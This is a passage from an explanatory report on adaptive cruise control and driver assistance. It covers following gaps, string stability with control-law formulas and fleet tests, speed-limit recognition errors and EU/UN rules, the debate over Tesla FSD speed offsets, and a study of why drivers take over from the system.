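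| Setting | Initial gap | ACC responds after 0.5 s | ACC responds after 2 s | Driver brakes after 1 s | Driver brakes after 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 s | 24 m | 13 m left | collision | collision | collision |
| 1.0 s | 31 m | 20 m left | 5 m left | just touches | collision |
| 1.5 s | 46 m | 35 m left | 20 m left | 15 m left | just touches |
| 2.2 s | 67 m | 56 m left | 41 m left | 37 m left | 21 m left |

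The figures in the ACC columns are slightly too favourable because they ignore the jerk limit. Not all the collisions would be severe. At the 0.8-second setting, a driver who reacts after one second would hit the lead vehicle with a speed difference of about 6 m/s (22 km/h), because both cars have been braking. At 50 km/h, the figures in the driver columns fall by more than half, so the same 1.5-second gap leaves only 7 metres after a one-second reaction.

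These figures support a long gap, but at 110 km/h the 2.2-second setting leaves 67 metres of open road, which other drivers will move into. AAA's testers chose the closest settings for that reason. ACC brakes to restore the gap after each cut-in, so a driver who picks a long gap for comfort in dense traffic may end up with more braking.

A car that cuts in and settles at an ordinary distance delays the driver behind by perhaps two seconds, so ten cut-ins add about twenty seconds to the journey. The annoyance probably comes more from being overtaken and braking repeatedly than from the delay, and drivers queuing behind may resent the empty road in front of the ACC car.

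Longer gaps also reduce the number of cars a lane can carry. At 110 km/h, a lane of 4.5-metre cars can carry about 3,100 cars an hour at a time gap of 1.0 second, 2,200 at 1.5 seconds and 1,500 at 2.2 seconds. Lapardhaja, Yagantekin and colleagues warn in *Unlocking Potential Capacity Benefits of Electric Vehicles (EVs) with Adaptive Cruise Control* that ACC may reduce bottleneck capacity, contrary to what people expect of automation.

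### How a small slowdown grows

The gap setting also affects how a slowdown passes to the cars behind. Suppose the first car in a line slows by 3 m/s. The second car needs time to slow, so the gap between them shrinks. If the gap becomes too short, the second car has to drive more slowly than the first for a while to restore it, and the third car then faces a larger slowdown than the second did. When this repeats along the line, light braking at the front can become hard braking at the back. A line is string stable if the slowdown instead shrinks as it passes from car to car.

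A longer time gap helps because the car's target following distance depends on its speed. When the car slows by 3 m/s, that distance shrinks by 3 metres at a 1.0-second setting and by 6.6 metres at 2.2 seconds. The gap can close by that much while the car slows down, without the car having to drop below the lead vehicle's speed to reopen it.

The textbook control law makes this exact. Let the lead vehicle's speed rise and fall slightly in a smooth wave, with ω measuring how fast the wave repeats (in radians per second). The distance changes at a rate equal to lead speed minus own speed, so taking the rate of change of both sides of the law removes distance from it. The size of the following car's speed swing, divided by the lead vehicle's, is then given by:

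ratio² = (k1² + k2²ω²) ÷ ((k1 − ω²)² + (k1h + k2)²ω²)

The swing does not grow if the top is no larger than the bottom. Multiplying out the bottom, cancelling the terms that appear in both and dividing by k1ω² leaves:

k1h² + 2k2h ≥ 2 − ω²/k1

The last term makes the condition easier to meet for rapid waves, so even a short setting smooths out quick jitter. Very slow waves, for which ω is close to zero, are the hardest to damp. To keep every wave from growing, the system needs:

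k1h² + 2k2h ≥ 2

This is the earlier condition for softer gains with both sides multiplied by two. With the illustrative gains (k1 = 0.1 and k2 = 0.4), it becomes 0.1h² + 0.8h ≥ 2, so the threshold is a time gap of 2.0 seconds. The next table shows a wave that repeats every 31 seconds, the one that grows fastest at the 1.0-second setting. The first car's speed swings 2 m/s above and below its average.

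| Time gap | k1h² + 2k2h | Change from each car to the next | Swing at the seventh car behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 0.90 | +10% | 3.9 m/s |
| 1.5 s | 1.43 | +2% | 2.3 m/s |
| 2.0 s | 2.00 | −5% | 1.4 m/s |
| 2.2 s | 2.24 | −7% | 1.2 m/s |

A fixed distance also fails this condition, because with h at zero the left side is zero whatever the gains are. The car in the US experiment held a nearly constant 24 metres at low speed. If its controller aims for a fixed distance there, it would amplify slow waves in stop-and-go traffic, where drivers meet most of them.

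Delays raise the threshold. If the measurements of the lead vehicle arrive τ seconds late while the car knows its own speed at once, as Gunter and colleagues assume, the condition for slow waves becomes:

k1h² + 2k2h − 2τ(k1h + k2) ≥ 2

With the illustrative gains, a delay of half a second raises the threshold from 2.0 to 2.5 seconds, and a delay of one second raises it to 3.1. Hardly any driver would accept a gap of 3.1 seconds, which is 95 metres at 110 km/h.

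Commercial systems fall well short even without counting delays. Gunter and colleagues fitted gains and time gaps for the seven cars at their shortest and longest settings, which give values of k1h² + 2k2h between 0.30 and 0.89. The longest gap reduces the problem in most of the cars but does not remove it.

Radio links between cars, which ordinary ACC lacks, can allow a shorter gap without losing string stability. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* quotes a formula for the shortest string-stable time gap: 2 × (lag + radio delay) ÷ (2ka + 1), where ka is the weight the controller gives to acceleration. If lag and delay total 0.6 seconds, the gap must be at least 1.2 seconds when the controller ignores acceleration, but only 0.4 seconds when ka is 1.

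### Tests of commercial cars in a line

*Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (2019) reports that, after tests of three ACC cars in 2003, a research team predicted that cars then on sale would substantially overshoot in speed and distance whenever the vehicle ahead changed speed. The paper found the same weakness in an electric luxury saloon, so an electric motor's quick response does not automatically prevent it.

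The clearest demonstration is an eight-car test by Gunter and colleagues. Seven identical cars, all using ACC at the shortest setting, followed a computer-controlled lead car at 50 mph (80 km/h). The lead car then slowed quickly to 44 mph. Each follower braked more strongly than the one ahead, until the last had lost 25 mph. This took it below the minimum speed for its ACC, which switched off and left the driver in control. The initial 6 mph slowdown had more than quadrupled over seven cars, growing by an average of about 23% per car.

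A simulation with the fitted control law had predicted that the last car would slow only to about 33 mph, so the simple law underestimated the instability of the real cars, at least in this test. Simulations also showed differences between car models. One SUV at its shortest gap setting switched off ACC once the line was longer than four vehicles, while the hybrid kept it on in lines of up to fifteen.

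Most later tests point the same way. Those below come from the review by Korbmacher and colleagues, with years of publication.

| Test | Cars | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Milanés and Shladover, 2014 | Four, with ordinary ACC and then with radio links | Unstable with ACC, stable with radio links |
| AstaZero track, Sweden, 2020 | Five, from four manufacturers | Clear signs of instability |
| He and others, public road, 2020 | Three ACC cars between two driven by hand | Less stable, and used more energy |
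| Li and others, 2021 | Two ACC cars behind one driven by hand | Swings grew, depending on gap setting and speed |
| ZalaZONE track, Hungary, 2021 | Ten | Unstable |

Knoop, Wang and colleagues drove seven partially automated cars in a line for almost 500 km on public roads in the Netherlands. Other drivers kept moving into the line. According to the review, lines of more than three or four cars also became too unstable, with a risk of collision when speeds started to fluctuate.

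Donà, Mattas and colleagues (2024) report in *Stability Issues in Adaptive Cruise Control System and Traffic Implication* that current ACC cars may lack even platoon stability, a simpler requirement than string stability. According to the 2025 review, commercial systems are not string stable because manufacturers prefer a smooth, comfortable ride, which makes the cars respond slowly.

Studies disagree about whether long gaps make ACC stable. The compilers of the ACC recordings that Zhou and colleagues used concluded that short settings amplify disturbances and longer ones promote stability, but Gunter and colleagues found instability at every setting. *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (2026) notes the same conflict and adds that most studies do not separate electric cars from those with engines. Different gains and delays could easily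 explain the conflict, since they move the threshold for stability above or below the longest setting a car offers.

### What a driver several cars back feels

A driver near the back of such a line feels the car brake for no visible reason. In the eight-car test, the last driver had to take over although nothing on the road ahead had required slowing by more than 6 mph. A driver could easily mistake this for false braking, even though the sensors had measured the lead vehicle correctly.

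In the calculated wave at the 1.0-second setting, the first car's braking peaks at 0.4 m/s², which most people would hardly notice. In the tenth car behind it, the peak is just over 1 m/s², at the edge of what people find comfortable, and the braking repeats every half minute. A wave that slow is probably not a main cause of motion sickness, but the driver still has to judge each time whether the car will brake enough.

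Changing the gap setting does little for a driver's own comfort if a wave of braking has already grown in front of them. A longer gap mostly benefits the people behind, because it lets the car pass on a smaller slowdown than it receives, provided the controller's gains and delays allow it.

### Does this happen in ordinary traffic?

Researchers disagree more about this than about the tests. Early simulations predicted large benefits. In one from 2001, described by Korbmacher and colleagues, traffic jams almost disappeared when 20% of cars had a particular kind of ACC. These simulations assumed well-behaved controllers, but the cars manufacturers later sold respond more slowly.

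However, there is evidence from physical experiments that controlled cars can help. In a 2018 experiment, 21 cars drove round a circular track until waves formed. When one of them switched to automatic control with a long time gap, the traffic became noticeably smoother. The CIRCLES project later put 100 cars with specially trained controllers on a motorway and reported better flow and fewer stop-and-go waves. Both experiments used controllers designed for this purpose, so they provide little evidence about the ACC sold in ordinary cars.

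The comparison with human drivers is the hardest part, because studies disagree on whether people damp small disturbances or amplify them. In the 25-car line in Hefei, Zhou and colleagues saw small disturbances fade. They argue that the extra room people leave at higher speeds absorbs a slowdown before it reaches the next car. But in a 2008 experiment, 22 people driving round a circular track produced a jam without any obstacle. Rui Jiang, a co-author of the Hefei study, also led two earlier experiments that the 2025 review cites as evidence that human driving is unstable. The settings may explain some of the disagreement, because a wave on a circular track keeps coming back to the same drivers, while on a straight road it leaves the line at the last car.

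Zhou and colleagues simulated a matching line of ACC cars rather than driving one, using a model fitted to commercial systems. The simulated line developed six bands of stop-and-go traffic. This supports the direction of the effect but not its size, because the simulated cars seem to accelerate and brake too hard to represent real ones. Even in the calmest scenario, their typical (root-mean-square) acceleration was 6.2 m/s², although the controller could request no more than 3 m/s². The researchers attribute the excess to hard braking in the waves, but a real driver would have taken over long before that point.

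Traffic also mixes ACC cars with others. If 30% of drivers used ACC and were spread at random, about one in 4,600 groups of seven consecutive cars would consist entirely of ACC users. At 50%, one in 128 would. Lines of identical cars at the shortest setting are therefore close to a worst case for today's roads. Tests of such lines don't show whether a single ACC car makes the traffic behind it better or worse, because that depends on how the driver it replaces would have followed. Gunter and colleagues caution that commercial ACC may still amplify disturbances less than people do, but their tests did not compare the two.

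## Why does the car's choice of speed clash with the driver's?

When no slower vehicle is ahead, ACC drives at the set speed. In many cars a camera or map can now change that speed, and drivers object for three reasons. The car may have the wrong limit because it misread a sign or relied on an old map. It may have the right limit, but the driver doesn't want to keep to it. Or it may take a bend, turn or roundabout at a speed that feels too slow or too fast. Better cameras and maps would reduce the errors, but they would not settle disagreements about how fast to drive.

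### How the car works out the limit

The camera reads signs as the car passes them. The map holds a limit for each stretch of road, and satellite positioning shows which stretch the car is on. When the two limits differ, the software has to pick one. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets the rules for intelligent speed assistance, the speed-limit aid that the EU requires in new cars. It gives a physical sign with a number on it precedence over any other information in the car.

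Letting the camera override the map makes sense in roadworks, where the map is usually out of date. But it can introduce an error beside a slip road, where the camera may read a sign meant only for traffic leaving the road and replace the map's correct limit.

| Situation | What can go wrong with the camera | What can go wrong with the map |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit on a slip road | It reads the sign from the main road | A position error of a few metres puts the car on the slip road |
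| Temporary limit in roadworks | It misses a dirty, hidden or badly placed sign | It still has the normal limit |
| Limit for certain hours, weather or vehicles | It reads the number but not the condition | It has one limit for all conditions |
| Recently changed limit | It has no new sign to read if the car joins from a side road | It has the old limit until the next update |
| Town or motorway sign without a number | The software does not know that country's sign | It has the boundary in the wrong place |

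An MG4 owner describes the slip-road error in the forum thread *All new cars now have to have speed limiters*. The owner was using the car's speed limiter on a large roundabout with a 40 mph limit when it detected a 20 mph sign about 20 yards into the first exit and suddenly slowed the car from about 35 mph to 20. One anecdote doesn't show how common this is, but an ACC system that follows signs could make the same mistake. The EU rules cap the braking of an automatic speed-limit function at 3 m/s². A car braking that hard still loses 6 m/s (22 km/h) in the two seconds a surprised driver might need to press the accelerator.

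The rules do not require the system to account for speed limits that depend on the weather, the time of day or whether the car is towing a trailer. It may assume the most common condition instead, so a car that shows the daytime limit at night can count as correct.

Carmakers have to offer map updates at least once a year, free for the first seven years, but the owner may have to install them, so a car's maps can be out of date. The British consumer organisation Which?, in *‘Dangerous’, ‘annoying’ and ‘absolutely hopeless’*, advises drivers to ask their dealer for updates and suggests switching speed assistance off on roads where it has given wrong alerts before.

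### How often the limit is wrong

To get EU approval, a system has to show the right speed limit for at least 90% of a 400 km test drive, and for at least 80% of the distance on each of three road types. A car can therefore show the wrong limit for up to 40 km and still pass.

Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, thinks distance is the wrong measure. It checked three cars at every change of speed limit, ignoring delays of up to two seconds. According to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*, the worst, an MG ZS, had the right limit for 91.3% of the distance but at only 74.3% of the changes. The best, a BMW i5, scored 98.4% by distance and 90.3% by changes.

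The two measures differ so much because some limits apply only over short stretches. Suppose a 20 km country road has an 80 km/h limit, except for one kilometre at 50 km/h through a village. A car that misses the village limit is right for 95% of the distance but gets one of the two changes wrong. It is also wrong where speed matters most, so Thatcham's measure seems closer to what a driver cares about.

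All three cars at times showed limits that do not exist on British roads, including 5, 15 and 100 mph. Software could catch these by checking each reading against a list of legal limits, but it would miss a wrong limit that is on the list. Thatcham warns that misreadings could cause harsh braking or unwanted acceleration in a car with ACC, but its test measured only what the cars displayed, not how they drove. A misreading is only an annoyance if the car asks the driver to confirm each new limit.

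Three cars are a small sample, and Thatcham estimates that their systems make up about 10% of those in new cars. Still, Euro NCAP had rated the speed assistance in the MG and in BMW's 5 Series, which includes the i5, as "adequate" after track tests and 60-mile drives on mixed roads. Euro NCAP is now moving to about 1,200 miles of road testing per car in at least three countries, which should expose more of these errors.

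### Why the car slows so early for a sign

Even when the car has the right limit, it can seem to slow too soon. The distance it needs is:

distance = (starting speed² − final speed²) ÷ (2 × braking)

Slowing from 100 to 70 km/h means going from 27.8 to 19.4 m/s.

| Braking | Distance | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s² | 394 m | 16.7 s |
| 1 m/s² | 197 m | 8.3 s |
| 2 m/s² | 98 m | 4.2 s |
| 3 m/s² | 66 m | 2.8 s |

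A car travelling at 100 km/h that brakes at a comfortable 1 m/s² has to start almost 200 metres before a 70 km/h sign to pass it at that speed. The driver may not have noticed the sign yet, and many drivers would only lift off the accelerator as they reached it. To them, the car is slowing on an open road for no reason, perhaps with another car close behind. Slowing early adds only about 1.3 seconds compared with holding 100 km/h up to the sign, so the irritation probably comes more from the traffic behind and from not knowing why the car has slowed.

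Predictive speed control needs a map to start that early. A car that relies on its camera slows too late instead. The EU rules allow two seconds after the sign for the system to recognise it and another 1.5 seconds for an automatic speed function to respond. At 100 km/h the car covers 97 metres in that time. If it then brakes at 1 m/s², it reaches 70 km/h nearly 300 metres after the sign. A driver worried about a speed camera will have braked long before that.

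### Bends, turns and roundabouts

No sign gives the right speed for most bends, so the car has to calculate one. A car going round a bend accelerates sideways, towards the inside of the curve, and the people in it feel pushed outwards. The size of that acceleration is speed² ÷ radius, which gives:

speed = √(tolerated sideways acceleration × radius)

On a bend with a radius of 200 metres, a car limited to a sideways acceleration of 2 m/s² will travel at up to √(2 × 200) = 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. A driver who is happy with 3 m/s² would take the same bend at 88 km/h and find the car too slow. A passenger who dislikes anything above 1 m/s² would prefer 51 km/h.

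UN Regulation 171, UNECE's rules for partial automation, requires the system to be able to adapt its speed to the road's curvature. The carmaker declares the maximum sideways acceleration at which the vehicle will stay in its lane, and for cars this may not exceed 3 m/s². Within that limit, the carmaker decides how the system chooses its speed, and the approval authority assesses the method. Two approved cars can therefore take the same bend at quite different speeds.

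The car's chosen speed varies with the square root of the curve's radius, so an error in the radius causes a proportionally smaller error in speed. If the map gives the radius as 150 metres instead of 200, the car chooses 62 km/h instead of 72. The driver would still notice the car slowing by 10 km/h too much.

The formula also leaves out how far the driver can see. Suppose a hedge on the inside of the 200-metre bend limits the view to 40 metres. A driver who takes one second to react and then brakes at 5 m/s² needs 60 metres to stop from 72 km/h. To stop within the 40 metres they can see, they would have to drive at about 56 km/h. The car's speed would be comfortable in the bend, but the driver would have good reason to slow down.

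If the driver has not entered a route, the car may not know which way the driver will go at a turn or roundabout. It may slow for an exit the driver does not want, or approach a turn as if the road went straight on. On a roundabout with a radius of 20 metres, the same lateral acceleration of 2 m/s² gives a speed of only 23 km/h. A speed based on curvature also does not allow for traffic already on the roundabout, which may require the car to stop.

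### When the driver wants to go faster than the limit

Monfort, Reagan and colleagues (2022), in *Speeding behavior while using adaptive cruise control and lane centering*, measured how ACC affects speeding in free-flowing traffic. The lead author works at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that insurers fund. Forty drivers from the Boston area each drove a 2017 Volvo S90 or a 2016 Range Rover Evoque for about four weeks. They sped in 77% of their driving without ACC, 95% with ACC, and 96% with both ACC and lane centring.

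When drivers sped, they also exceeded the limit by slightly more with ACC or partial automation on. The effect was largest on limited-access roads with a 55 mph limit. Speeders there averaged about 8 mph over the limit, and the systems added a little more than 1 mph, according to IIHS's *Adaptive cruise control spurs drivers to speed* (2021).

A person driving by hand drifts above and below their intended speed, while ACC holds it, so somebody who aims for 3 mph over the limit will exceed the limit almost all the time with ACC on. Drivers may therefore speed more often with ACC without having become more reckless. The buttons may also have contributed to the speeding, since both cars let drivers change the set speed in steps of 5 mph. Drivers may also switch ACC on when they already intend to drive fast, which this kind of comparison cannot fully rule out.

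IIHS estimates that the extra 1 mph or so raises the risk of a fatal crash by about 10%. This figure comes from a common formula that links speed to crash outcomes, not from crashes in the study. It also assumes that ACC changes only speed. If drivers with ACC keep a longer gap, or if the system responds sooner than they would when traffic slows, the risk could rise by less or even fall.

The estimate also depends on the formula. In a widely used version, fatal-crash risk rises with the fourth power of average speed, so going from 63 to 64 mph would add about 6.5%, and a 10% rise in risk would take an increase of about 1.5 mph. The estimate is therefore plausible as a rough figure for the effect of speed alone, but it isn't precise to two digits.

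Neither car tied the set speed to the posted limit. Each car did what its drivers asked, so they did not clash with it over speed. The clash appears when regulators or carmakers try to make the car keep to the limit.

### What the EU rules force the car to do

Intelligent speed assistance has been compulsory in new cars in the EU since 2024. Every system has to work out the speed limit and display it when the car is exceeding it. The carmaker chooses whether the system warns the driver or tries to hold the car to the limit.

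With either type, the driver still chooses the speed. The driver can override automatic speed control by pressing the accelerator harder, and can switch the whole system off. It comes back on each time the driver starts the car, so some owners switch it off from the menu every morning.

Some cars warn a speeding driver by vibrating the accelerator or making it harder to press, but a driver using ACC normally has no foot on the pedal. The rules therefore require the car, while ACC is on, either to slow to the limit by itself or to give a flashing signal and a sound. If it only warns, ACC may go on holding 110 km/h in a 100 km/h zone. The sound starts after five seconds at that speed and must stop within another five, because the European Commission wanted to limit annoyance.

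In a Which? survey, 46% of users switched the system off at least some of the time. Most of those who had disabled it felt they did not need it, which suggests that better sign recognition would persuade only some of them to keep it on. People can also support a safety rule for everybody and still find it irritating in their own car. Road-safety charity Brake found that two-thirds of British drivers wanted speed assistance, AEB and drowsiness detection to be compulsory in new cars, yet 35% had switched off at least one safety feature.

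How irritating it is depends a good deal on the car. Gibson's *Why's my car beeping and bonging at me?* presents a test of speed assistance and driver monitoring in seven big-selling cars, published by the British magazine Auto Express in November 2026. *הסינים וטסלה בתחתית* (2026), from the Israeli site Walla, reports large differences between the cars, with the Jaecoo and Leapmotor models last and the Tesla also criticised. The ranking combines several kinds of assistance, so a low place does not necessarily mean that a car misreads more signs. But all seven models are sold under similar rules, so the differences suggest that carmakers could remove some of the annoyance without a change in the law.

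### What UN Regulation 171 adds for partial automation

The UN rules go further than the EU's, but they apply only to systems that steer as well as control speed. UNECE's original 2024 text requires the system to display the speed limit continuously and to aim to determine the limit for the car's own lane. The driver may still set a higher maximum speed, up to the highest limit in the country, but the car must then show a visual signal while it exceeds the posted limit.

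When the limit drops below the current maximum, the system must lower its speed to match. If a driver has chosen 110 km/h in a 100 km/h zone and the limit falls to 80, the maximum becomes 80, and the driver has to raise it again to go faster. The carmaker may instead let the driver confirm or reject each change before it takes effect. The rules forbid a default offset, which is a standing instruction such as "always drive 10% above the limit". Ford's BlueCruise, by contrast, let American drivers exceed the limit by up to 20 mph.

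The text is a compromise. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, wanted the system to enforce the limits it detected but let drivers exceed them by pressing the accelerator. ETSC argued that drivers have no justification for setting a speed above the limit, according to GlobalAutoRegs, which publishes records of UN meetings on vehicle rules. The working party chose a different option and noted the positions of ETSC and Norway.

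Drivers who speed using the accelerator have to hold it down, so they keep deciding to speed for as long as they do it. If they set the speed with a button instead, they decide once and the car maintains that speed.

### Tesla's speed styles

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which is partial automation despite its name, lets drivers choose a driving style. SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention* lists Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max, which drives faster and changes lanes more often than Hurry. Tesla added a slower style, called Sloth, around the same time. According to release notes quoted by The Autopian, the car's speed depends on the driver's profile, the speed limit and the surrounding traffic, so the driver cannot know in advance what speed the car will choose.

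A Model Y owner complained to NHTSA that the car drives too fast. The complaint, reproduced in vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11695916* (2025), objects that an update removed the option to cap how far the car exceeds the speed limit, for example at 10 or 15%. The owner writes that the Standard style now often speeds on highways and makes aggressive lane changes. This is a single unverified complaint, and it differs from the usual clash, in which the driver wants to go faster than the car does.

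In October 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla for information about Mad Max. The agency added that the driver is fully responsible for obeying traffic laws, Carrier Management reported. Earlier that month it had opened an investigation into 2.9 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving, after dozens of reports of traffic violations and crashes.

European regulators have concentrated on how the function is designed. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, became the first in the EU to approve the system in April 2026. Drivers there could set an offset of up to 50%, or 75 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. In September, ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) called on the EU and its member states to reject the function. Regulation 171 prohibits an offset that stays in force, so its wording supports the complaint unless the approval rests on an exemption.

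Sweden's transport administration also objected to the function and opposed EU approval unless Tesla removed it, according to a Reuters report cited in *自动驾驶可以超速？* (周, 2026). It argued that a system designed to exceed speed limits systematically could weaken the law and reduce the safety benefit people expect from automation.

In a Belgian road test over three days in July 2026, the group Johanna.be drove about 400 km with Tesla FSD, mostly on low-speed streets. *Tesla FSD zu schnell in Tempo 30* (Schock, 2026) reports that the car was too fast on 55% of the stretches with a 30 km/h limit, at 44 km/h on average. The braking distance from 44 km/h is more than twice that from 30 km/h. The group campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists and chose roads where speeding does most harm, so the result does not describe the system's driving in general. Misread limits, the chosen settings and the speed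 of other traffic could each have contributed to the speeding.

As a compromise, the German transport ministry would accept speeds up to 10% above the limit because small excesses can sometimes smooth the flow of traffic (Nedelea, *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*). On 3 November, RDW approved a cut in the maximum offset above the speed limit from 50% to 10% (Afonso, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, 2026). The offset will also return to zero each time the driver starts the car, and other speed functions will be off by default (IT之家, *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整*, 2026). EU member states may vote on approving the system on 15 December (ETSC, *Q&A*, 2026).

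Resetting the offset may matter as much as the lower cap, because a driver who wants to exceed the limit has to choose to do so on each trip. This brings the function closer to the UN rule against default offsets but still lets drivers set an offset.

### Strict limits or driver discretion?

The case for strict limits rests mainly on the physics of crashes. If fatal-crash risk rises with the fourth power of speed, driving 10% faster raises it by 46%. Driving at 110 km/h instead of 100 saves only 33 seconds over ten kilometres. A limit is also a legal maximum, and a carmaker that sells a function for exceeding it makes speeding easier for people who might not otherwise speed.

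Those who want to leave the choice of speed to the driver can cite Thatcham's results. A car that gets a quarter of speed-limit changes wrong should not make the final decision, particularly if it brakes for a limit that does not exist. A driver can also see a crowded pavement or a clear road, and may have good reason to go slower or slightly faster than the car proposes. The German argument about traffic flow is somewhat convincing where everybody else is speeding, but less so as more cars keep to the limit.

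The other practical problem is whether drivers would accept tighter restrictions. IIHS suggests these might help, provided they do not put risky drivers off ACC altogether. Its draft *Intelligent Speed Assistance Test and Rating Protocol* (2026) cites a survey in which about half of drivers would accept a car that actively slowed them. Carscoops' *One In Five Drivers Switches Off The Safety Tech* describes a survey of 1,350 British motorists for a dealer group, in which 25.9% of those with ACC never used it, though the reasons may have nothing to do with speed.

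The arguments conflict less than they seem to, because most of the case for discretion concerns speed limits the car has identified incorrectly. When the camera and the map agree on the limit, the car could hold that speed and let the driver exceed it with the accelerator. When they disagree, the car could keep its current speed and prompt the driver to confirm any change. Regulation 171 already allows the driver to confirm a change, but if the prompt appeared at every slip road, the owner would soon switch the system off, as other owners do.

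## Why do drivers take over, and what do their takeovers show?

When drivers disagree with ACC about braking, the gap or the speed, they can press a pedal or change a setting straight away, and cars can record every such takeover. Takeover counts are an imperfect measure of what drivers dislike, because drivers also take over to leave the motorway or stop at a red light, and they put up with some behaviour they dislike.

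### Three reasons for taking over

Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, sort takeovers by the reason behind them. The situation may be outside what the system handles, such as a red light. The system may have wrong information, such as an old speed limit. Or the system may be working as its designers intended while the driver wants something else. Each reason can lead a driver to either pedal:

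| Reason | Driver brakes | Driver accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Outside what the system handles | To give way at a junction | To overtake |
| Wrong information | ACC has not detected the car ahead | ACC is still following a car that has turned off |
| Driver wants something else | The car takes a turn too fast | The car enters a roundabout too slowly |

Pedal data alone cannot show why a driver took over. Suppose a car with ACC on approaches a junction at 70 km/h and the driver brakes to 50. The driver may be giving way to another car, have noticed that ACC has not detected a tractor ahead, or find 70 too fast. The recorded pedal use and speed would be the same in all three cases. The sensor log may not help either, since a tractor that the sensors missed will not be in it.

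Even a driver's own explanation for taking over can be hard to classify. At high speed, Ford's ACC is designed not to respond to stationary vehicles, so a driver who brakes for one has reached a limit of the system, though most drivers would call the lack of response a detection error. A driver who brakes early for slow traffic may want a gentler approach or may doubt that ACC will respond at all.

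### The Porsche commuter study

Schwager and colleagues asked drivers why they took over. They lent company employees a Porsche Cayenne or 911 for a week of commuting in south-western Germany. The cars had predictive speed control with ACC, and the drivers steered. After each takeover, drivers used a phone in the car to record what they had pressed, where, why and what they had wanted instead. The study used drivers who already knew the system and their route, because people in earlier trials had driven more cautiously when either was new to them.

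Of the 26 people who took part, 17 provided usable data, covering 165 drives, 4,334 km and 92.8 hours. The researchers counted 3,335 takeovers, or one every 1.7 minutes. That total includes changes to the set speed by lever, as well as some takeovers without a usable recording, which the researchers classified themselves if the reason was obvious. AAA's testers in Los Angeles, who recorded only apparent faults, intervened about once every 11 minutes.

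The table gives every driver equal weight, so people with long commutes do not dominate it.

| Reason | What the driver corrected | Share of takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Speed on a straight road | 25.6% |
| Preference | Speed at a bend, turn or roundabout | 14.4% |
| Preference | When the car sped up or slowed for a new limit | about 10% |
| Preference | How strongly the car accelerated | 2.3% |
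| Preference | How ACC followed the lead vehicle | 1.1% |
| System limit | Traffic the system does not handle | 27.7% |
| Wrong information | What ACC had detected | 7.0% |
| Wrong information | The speed limit | 5.3% |
| Other | Accidental, unexplained or other | about 6% |

Driver preference accounted for 53.7% of takeovers, system limits for 27.7% and wrong information for 12.3%. Of the takeovers at system limits, 47% were to give way, 25% were for red lights and 11% were to reactivate the system after a long stop.

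In roughly four-fifths of the preference takeovers, drivers wanted to go faster or speed up sooner. On straight roads, they mostly used the lever to set a speed slightly above the limit. Before a higher limit, they accelerated without waiting for the sign. They also found the speed in roundabouts too low far more often than too high. In turns, however, they wanted a lower speed as often as a higher one, so a carmaker that changed the speed there for everybody would please some drivers and annoy about as many others.

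Schwager and colleagues calculate that 66% of takeovers would be unnecessary if the system had perfect information and matched each driver's wishes. That is probably too optimistic as a design target, because in more than a quarter of all takeovers the driver went above the speed limit on a straight road or accelerated before a higher limit began. To make those unnecessary, the car would usually have to break the limit by itself.

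### Why so few takeovers concerned the following gap

Only 45 of the 3,335 takeovers were about how ACC followed the lead vehicle. Most of these happened in stop-and-go traffic, especially at traffic lights, where drivers pressed the accelerator to close the gap and often called ACC "too sluggish". The study was not designed to test whether drivers were content with the following gap, so the low count does not show that they were.

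Only 14% of the distance was on motorways. The researchers chose rural commutes because on a motorway ACC handles almost all the speed control and the predictive functions do little. They did not analyse changes to the gap setting, which is the most obvious way to correct a gap that feels wrong. They also classified reactions to cut-ins as system limits and detection errors as wrong information. Including detection errors raises ACC's share from about 1% to 8%.

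Those detection errors fit the earlier explanations of late and false braking. ACC had failed to detect a vehicle in 47% of cases and lost one too early in another 7%. In 24% it was still responding to a vehicle that had turned off or changed lanes, and in 22% it had selected the wrong target, such as a car parked at the roadside. So drivers took over about as often because ACC missed a vehicle as because it responded to an irrelevant one.

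### Takeovers and satisfaction

At the end of the week, nine of the 17 drivers said they were satisfied with the system, six were neutral and two were dissatisfied. All 17 agreed that they would be more satisfied if they had to take over less often.

The researchers then compared each driver's satisfaction with how often that driver had taken over, using Spearman's correlation, which compares rank orders and runs from −1 to +1. Drivers who took over more often per minute tended to be less satisfied (−0.60, p = 0.011). The correlation was −0.53 for takeovers due to preference or wrong information. For takeovers at system limits, it was −0.32, which was not statistically significant. Schwager and colleagues suggest that drivers forgive a system for situations it was not designed to handle.

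With only 17 people, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.15 and −0.85, and the gap between −0.53 and −0.32 is too small to show that drivers forgive one kind of takeover more than the other. The researchers tested eight correlations, and none would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple tests.

The correlation also does not establish causation. Frequent takeovers may annoy drivers, or drivers who dislike the system may take over more often. A winding route with many junctions could cause both the takeovers and the dislike. Commute length did not explain the result, but the researchers did not compare drivers on the same road. Drivers also had to record an explanation for every takeover, which could itself have lowered the ratings of those who took over most.

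Habits varied widely between drivers. Two drivers never set a speed above the limit, and only three ever set one below it. Six drivers made more than 80% of the takeovers in which the driver wanted to brake later for a lower speed limit. Few individual drivers may therefore have driven like the averages in the table.

### When drivers cancel or override ACC on a motorway

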